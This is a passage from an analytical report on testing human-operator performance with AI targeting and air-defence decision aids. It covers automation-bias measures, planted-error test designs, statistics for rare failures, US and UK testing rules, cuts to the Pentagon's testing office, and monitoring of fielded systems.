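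None of this justifies removing the person. The aid scored 95% in familiar conditions, and it might do worse than the analyst in a forest. That score also doesn't measure whether an attack would be lawful. A test still needs results for the aid alone, the person alone and the two together, in every condition that matters.

The sensitivity formula assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. It gives no usable answer for an operator who finds 20 targets out of 20, because *z*(100%) is infinite. Testers often add half a hit and half a miss, which turns 20 out of 20 into 97.6%. The formula also treats mistaking a full bus for a target as the same error as mistaking an empty truck for one, so testers should publish the raw counts too.

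Douer and Meyer propose measuring how much the person contributes with the ratio *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*), where *X* is the person's choice, *Y* is the system's classification and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the share of uncertainty about the person's choice that remains once the system's classification is known. It is 0 for someone who approves everything the system flags and nothing else, and 1 for someone whose choices are unrelated to the system's classifications. If the system flags half of all objects, a person who departs from its classification one time in ten, equally often in each direction, scores 0.47. A person who departs from it one time in a hundred scores 0.08.

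A unit could calculate this score from its logs without knowing which answers were right. But the score doesn't measure quality, since a person who decided by tossing a coin would get 1. A low score doesn't prove rubber-stamping either. An analyst and a classifier that are each right 95% of the time will agree so often that the analyst scores only 0.45, even if the analyst never saw the classifier's answers.

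### Comparing displays on the same cases

To compare a new display with an old one, testers should use the same cases for both. An analyst who sees an image twice may remember it, so testers usually divide the cases into sets and rotate the sets among groups of analysts.

| Analysts | Case set 1 | Case set 2 | Case set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No aid | Old display | New display |
| Group B | Old display | New display | No aid |
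| Group C | New display | No aid | Old display |

Each condition uses every image and every analyst, so neither an easy image set nor a talented group can make one display look better. The order should also vary, because people learn and get tired. Engineers can get the aid-alone result without analysts by running the software on all three sets.

Participants should be people who will use the system, with the training they would normally have and enough practice to form habits. On a ship, the test should involve the whole crew and its voice circuits, because the errors on the Vincennes passed from one person to another. This makes large tests expensive, since twenty-four operators make only four crews of six, half as many teams as in the Navy's TADMUS experiment.

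Testers should also impose the time limits of real use. Showing more evidence could improve a reviewer's decisions when there are ten minutes to read it but worsen them when there are only 20 seconds. Testing the same kinds of case at several time limits would show at what point the extra evidence stops helping.

Ordinary cases reveal little about how people handle a fault, so testers have to plant some.

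| Planted event | What to record |
|---|---|
| The IFF display loses half of all replies partway through a watch | Time until someone reports the fault, and shots at friendly aircraft before then |
| A target's label rests on a seven-year-old image, with a newer one on file | Whether the reviewer opens the newer image |
| The classifier gives a wrong label with high confidence on terrain it never trained on | Whether the analyst rejects the label, and how quickly |
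| A written summary changes "could be" to "confirms" | Whether the officer opens the source |
| A commander wants launchers prepared but not fired, while the system is in automatic mode | Whether anything launches |
| A real threat approaches and all the equipment works | How long the crew takes to act |

The last row prevents a display from winning merely because it makes crews hesitate. The Stark's crew held fire against a real attacker.

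The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a test with frequent errors will probably overstate the share that operators will catch in real use.

Testing at realistic error rates takes more time but is sometimes feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new display raises the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%, testers need roughly 100 machine errors under each display. If one label in 100 is wrong, analysts must review about 10,000 labels per display. With 24 analysts sharing the labels and spending 30 seconds on each, this takes every analyst about three and a half hours per display. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, it takes about 35 hours.

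The errors should also differ from one another. If all 24 analysts see the same four bad images, the test mostly measures how analysts respond to those four images.

### Reliance, awareness, workload and eye movements

The most direct measure of reliance is how often operators accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice. These two rates also determine how often they reject each kind, which covers all four reliance outcomes. The overall agreement rate is much less useful, because an analyst who agrees with a 90%-accurate classifier on 90% of labels may have rejected only incorrect labels or only correct ones. Counting decisions also doesn't show why someone accepted an incorrect label.

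Situation awareness means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In the freeze method, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s, testers stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operators questions, such as which aircraft are climbing, which identification rests on a single sensor, and where a particular contact will be in two minutes. They then check the answers against the simulator's record. In a simulation of the Vincennes, the question about climbing would have exposed the crew's main mistake while the aircraft was still miles away.

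The freeze method measures memory, but a good display means operators don't have to remember as much. An operator who can find an altitude in one second may have no reason to memorise it, and would fail the question. The interruption also disturbs the task, and operators can infer from the questions what to watch. Testers can instead leave the screens on and time the answers, but answering adds to the operator's work. Testers have to question each crew member separately, since a petty officer may know something that the captain doesn't.

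NASA's Task Load Index is the most widely used workload questionnaire. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. They usually answer after the session, so their ratings can miss one minute of overload among 50 quiet ones. A low rating is also ambiguous, because checking labels properly and approving them without looking can both feel easy. Adding a small second task, such as pressing a key at each tone, can reveal moments of overload because responses slow down, but the task also adds to the workload being measured.

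An eye tracker records where people look, in what order and for how long. It could show that a reviewer approved a target without looking at the date of the image, but not whether a reviewer who did look understood the date. It also doesn't record what people hear, or colours they may notice without looking straight at them.

These measures are most useful together. Say that a reviewer approves the target with the seven-year-old image. The eye tracker shows whether they looked at the date, and a question afterwards shows whether they understood that the evidence was old. If they never looked, the designer should move the date. If they looked but didn't understand, the designer should make the wording clearer. If they understood and approved anyway, the cause may be a deadline or the effort of rejecting a target, and rearranging the screen won't help much.

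### Errors too rare to test for

A test without errors proves less than people tend to expect. If a team's true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, that chance has to be 5% or less when *p* is 0.001:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

So the testers need about 3,000 trials with no errors. One error raises the number to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. Even a team with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, would fail the 3,000-trial test 78% of the time.

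If each air-defence scenario takes ten minutes, 3,000 trials take 500 hours. Even 3,000 trials would be too few to reliably reveal some known failures. In 2003, US Patriot units hit two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties. If each sortie had carried the same small risk, a test with 3,000 friendly aircraft would have had an 86% chance of producing no such hits.

Independence is also hard to achieve. Testers could get 3,000 trials by showing each of 100 images to 30 operators, but operators tend to fail on the same images. The 3,000 trials are then equivalent to roughly 3,000 / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones, where *m* is the number of operators per image and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors on the same image. With a correlation of only 0.1, that is about 770.

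It is easier to measure the classifier's error rate and the operators' rate of missing those errors separately than together. Engineers run the classifier on a very large set of labelled images and might find that it is wrong once in 100. Testers then show operators a few hundred of those errors. If operators miss 20% of them, about one label in 500 would be an uncaught machine error. This estimate is probably too low if the errors came close together in the test. Testers also have to count separately the correct labels that operators change to wrong ones.

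Increasing the sample size doesn't help with conditions that nobody thought to include. Testers can reduce this problem by deliberately looking for failures, using enemy tactics, odd angles and broken inputs as well as typical cases. This is better at finding faults than random trials, but it doesn't give an error rate.

### Rules that bind

A defence ministry's orders bind its own staff. In the US, Defense Department instructions and manuals set out what testing is required, and guidebooks explain how to carry it out, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), one of the department's information centres.

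Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty rule on new weapons, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. Whether a target-recommendation program counts as a "means or method of warfare" is debatable. If it does, the reviewing lawyers should see how operators and the system perform together, because they can learn little from the classifier's accuracy alone about how operators will use the system.

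The most detailed US requirements for testing are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing means testing under realistic conditions of use. The manual requires testers to evaluate, among other things:

- how usable the interface is
- how well the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for
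- whether the user recognises and reacts to unexpected behaviour
- how effective the person and the machine are together

These points cover much of what went wrong in the accidents, but the manual sets no general pass mark and leaves the details of the evaluation to each programme's test plan. It also includes a check for "confidence" between user and system, which an overtrusted system would pass easily. Its "workload" measure covers how much work the system can handle, though another passage calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators.

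The manual's rules on test data are stricter. Testers must hold a set of test cases that shares nothing with the developers' sets, and must not show it to the developers. The set has to include unfamiliar examples and allow for faulty inputs. The manual excludes generative AI until test methods mature, so it doesn't cover the language assistants that now answer officers' questions in Maven.

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires interfaces to be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. Interfaces must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

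The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Its definition of "semi-autonomous" includes weapons that find potential targets, present them to operators or rank them, as long as an operator still selects the target. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it may not cover software that only compiles a target list.

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before they enter service. Those officials must verify that the interface and training have been shown to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". Semi-autonomous systems don't need this senior review, but they must still meet the ordinary requirements for design, testing and legal review. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

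The directive does not generally require a human operator in the loop, and it permits autonomous weapons under conditions. A Pentagon official described the policy differently in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

The directive may already be changing. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required annual reviews after that. No revised text appears to be public, so the January 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but a panel's approval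 does not make them law.

The UK Ministry of Defence published the directive part of JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in November 2024. It is binding within the ministry but is not an Act of Parliament. It sets out how project teams are to apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI, including human-centricity, understanding and reliability, throughout a system's life.

### Advice

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises programmes on testing during development, before operational tests. Manufacturers must follow MIL-STD-1472, the US military's design standard for human engineering, when a contract requires it.

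The ICRC recommends that users have time to deliberate and be able to understand a system's output, challenge it and check it against another source. These recommendations rest on a legal obligation to assess the information available from all sources. The ICRC considers that someone who relies on a single system's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target is unlikely to meet that obligation. Testers could turn each recommendation into a measurement, such as the share of wrong outputs that users challenge, or how often they open a second source before approving.

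In the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, the chair's 2025 draft text included measures to reduce automation bias in operators. The draft isn't binding, and it would not cover most decision support because it concerns autonomous weapons. It also doesn't specify how a state would show that it had reduced the bias. One way would be to compare how often operators accept wrong advice before and after a change to the display.

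### Fewer people to check the tests

The office that issued the US manual, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has shrunk. Congress created it in 1983 to oversee weapons testing independently of the people who buy the weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, lists the office's authorised civilian posts by team. The total was 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The list probably omits some posts, because a letter from two Democratic members of Congress, published by Senator Warren (2026), cites the same audit for a drop from 126 to 30, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the cut at nearly 100. By any of these counts, the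 office lost at least about two-thirds of its posts before regaining 15.

The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Interface testing needs reviewers with the time and expertise to notice, for example, that a test plan compares operators with and without the aid but never reports how the aid performs alone.

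Oversight of testing is a particular gap for rapid programmes. Senator Warren's office quotes the audit as finding that only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition were on the testing office's oversight list in February 2026. The audit also raised concerns that the services might be using such routes to avoid operational tests. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of the weapons it covers, whatever the route and whether or not the testing office oversees them, but the requirement is less effective if few people check that it is met.

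Congress has tried to protect the office by requiring the Pentagon, in the defence act for 2026, to request enough money for the director to do the job. The two members of Congress argue that the Pentagon isn't doing this.

The office has also removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Those reports were one of the few places where outside researchers could learn whether a fielded system had known problems.

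An earlier GAO review, from December 2025, recommended that test policies require early involvement of testers, repeated test cycles and continuing feedback from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The Navy was the only service to reject a recommendation that test plans include agreements on how to get continuing user feedback, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). The Navy's rejection is unfortunate because operators are often the first to discover that a display is misleading.

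### Monitoring and re-testing

Test results apply to one version of the software, one display and one set of conditions, and all of them can change within weeks. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires a plan for monitoring each fielded system, criteria that trigger new tests, and timely detection of changes in the incoming data. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The directive on autonomous weapons has similar monitoring rules and requires tests of later changes to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features.

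Small random checks can detect a large change fairly quickly. Suppose 5% of confident labels are normally wrong, and analysts carefully check a random 50 of them each week. If six or more errors trigger an investigation, analysts can expect about two false alarms a year. If the error rate rises to 15%, each weekly check has a 78% chance of triggering an investigation. If it rises only to 7%, an investigation would take about seven weeks to trigger on average, so this method suits sudden failures better than slow decline.

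A unit should also monitor its operators, for example by tracking the share of labels they accept, the time they spend on each and how often they open the original evidence. If acceptance rises from 80% to 99% while the classifier stays the same, operators have probably stopped checking the labels.

Supervisors could also mix known errors into the daily work, as some airports do by projecting false weapons onto X-ray images of luggage. This measures performance under real conditions without a scheduled test. The danger in targeting is that a planted target could reach a strike list, so the software would have to reveal and remove each one before it left the analyst's screen. A headquarters that can't guarantee this should use a separate training queue.

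After a classifier update, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same stored images and list every label that changed. In the earlier example, an update corrected 80 errors and introduced 40. Testers would then mix the 40 new errors into ordinary work and see how many the analysts catch. With 40 errors, the result is accurate to within about 15 percentage points, which is rough but enough to show if analysts are missing most of them. If developers retrain the classifier every night, as Maven's did early in the war in Ukraine, even this check takes too long. Until it is finished, the unit could use the new version to search for targets and the old one for the labels that support a strike.

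Changes to the interface need testing too, even if the classifier stays the same. Moving the "accept" button, hiding a confidence score or starting the day with a pre-sorted list can change what people approve, and a software test would show no difference. New procedures can have the same effect. A test with one simulated false track and a real battalion headquarters giving the orders might have revealed the danger in the Patriot units' standby procedure in 2003.

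This monitoring depends on finding out which labels were wrong, and a strike may bury the evidence under rubble. Civilian-harm teams are one of the few sources of this information in the US military, because they investigate reports that a target was misidentified. The cuts that left Central Command's team with one person therefore also weakened the testing of the command's software. In 2025 the Pentagon also moved to close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had established by law to collect lessons from such cases.

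Checking only strikes would give a biased picture because it leaves out every hostile object that the system missed and every harmless one that an analyst rejected as a target. A unit can correct some of this bias by sending a drone back to photograph a random sample of objects that nobody attacked. If it photographs 200 vehicles that the classifier passed as harmless and finds four launchers, it can estimate how many hostile objects the classifier missed, which an operator could not have learned from watching the screen.
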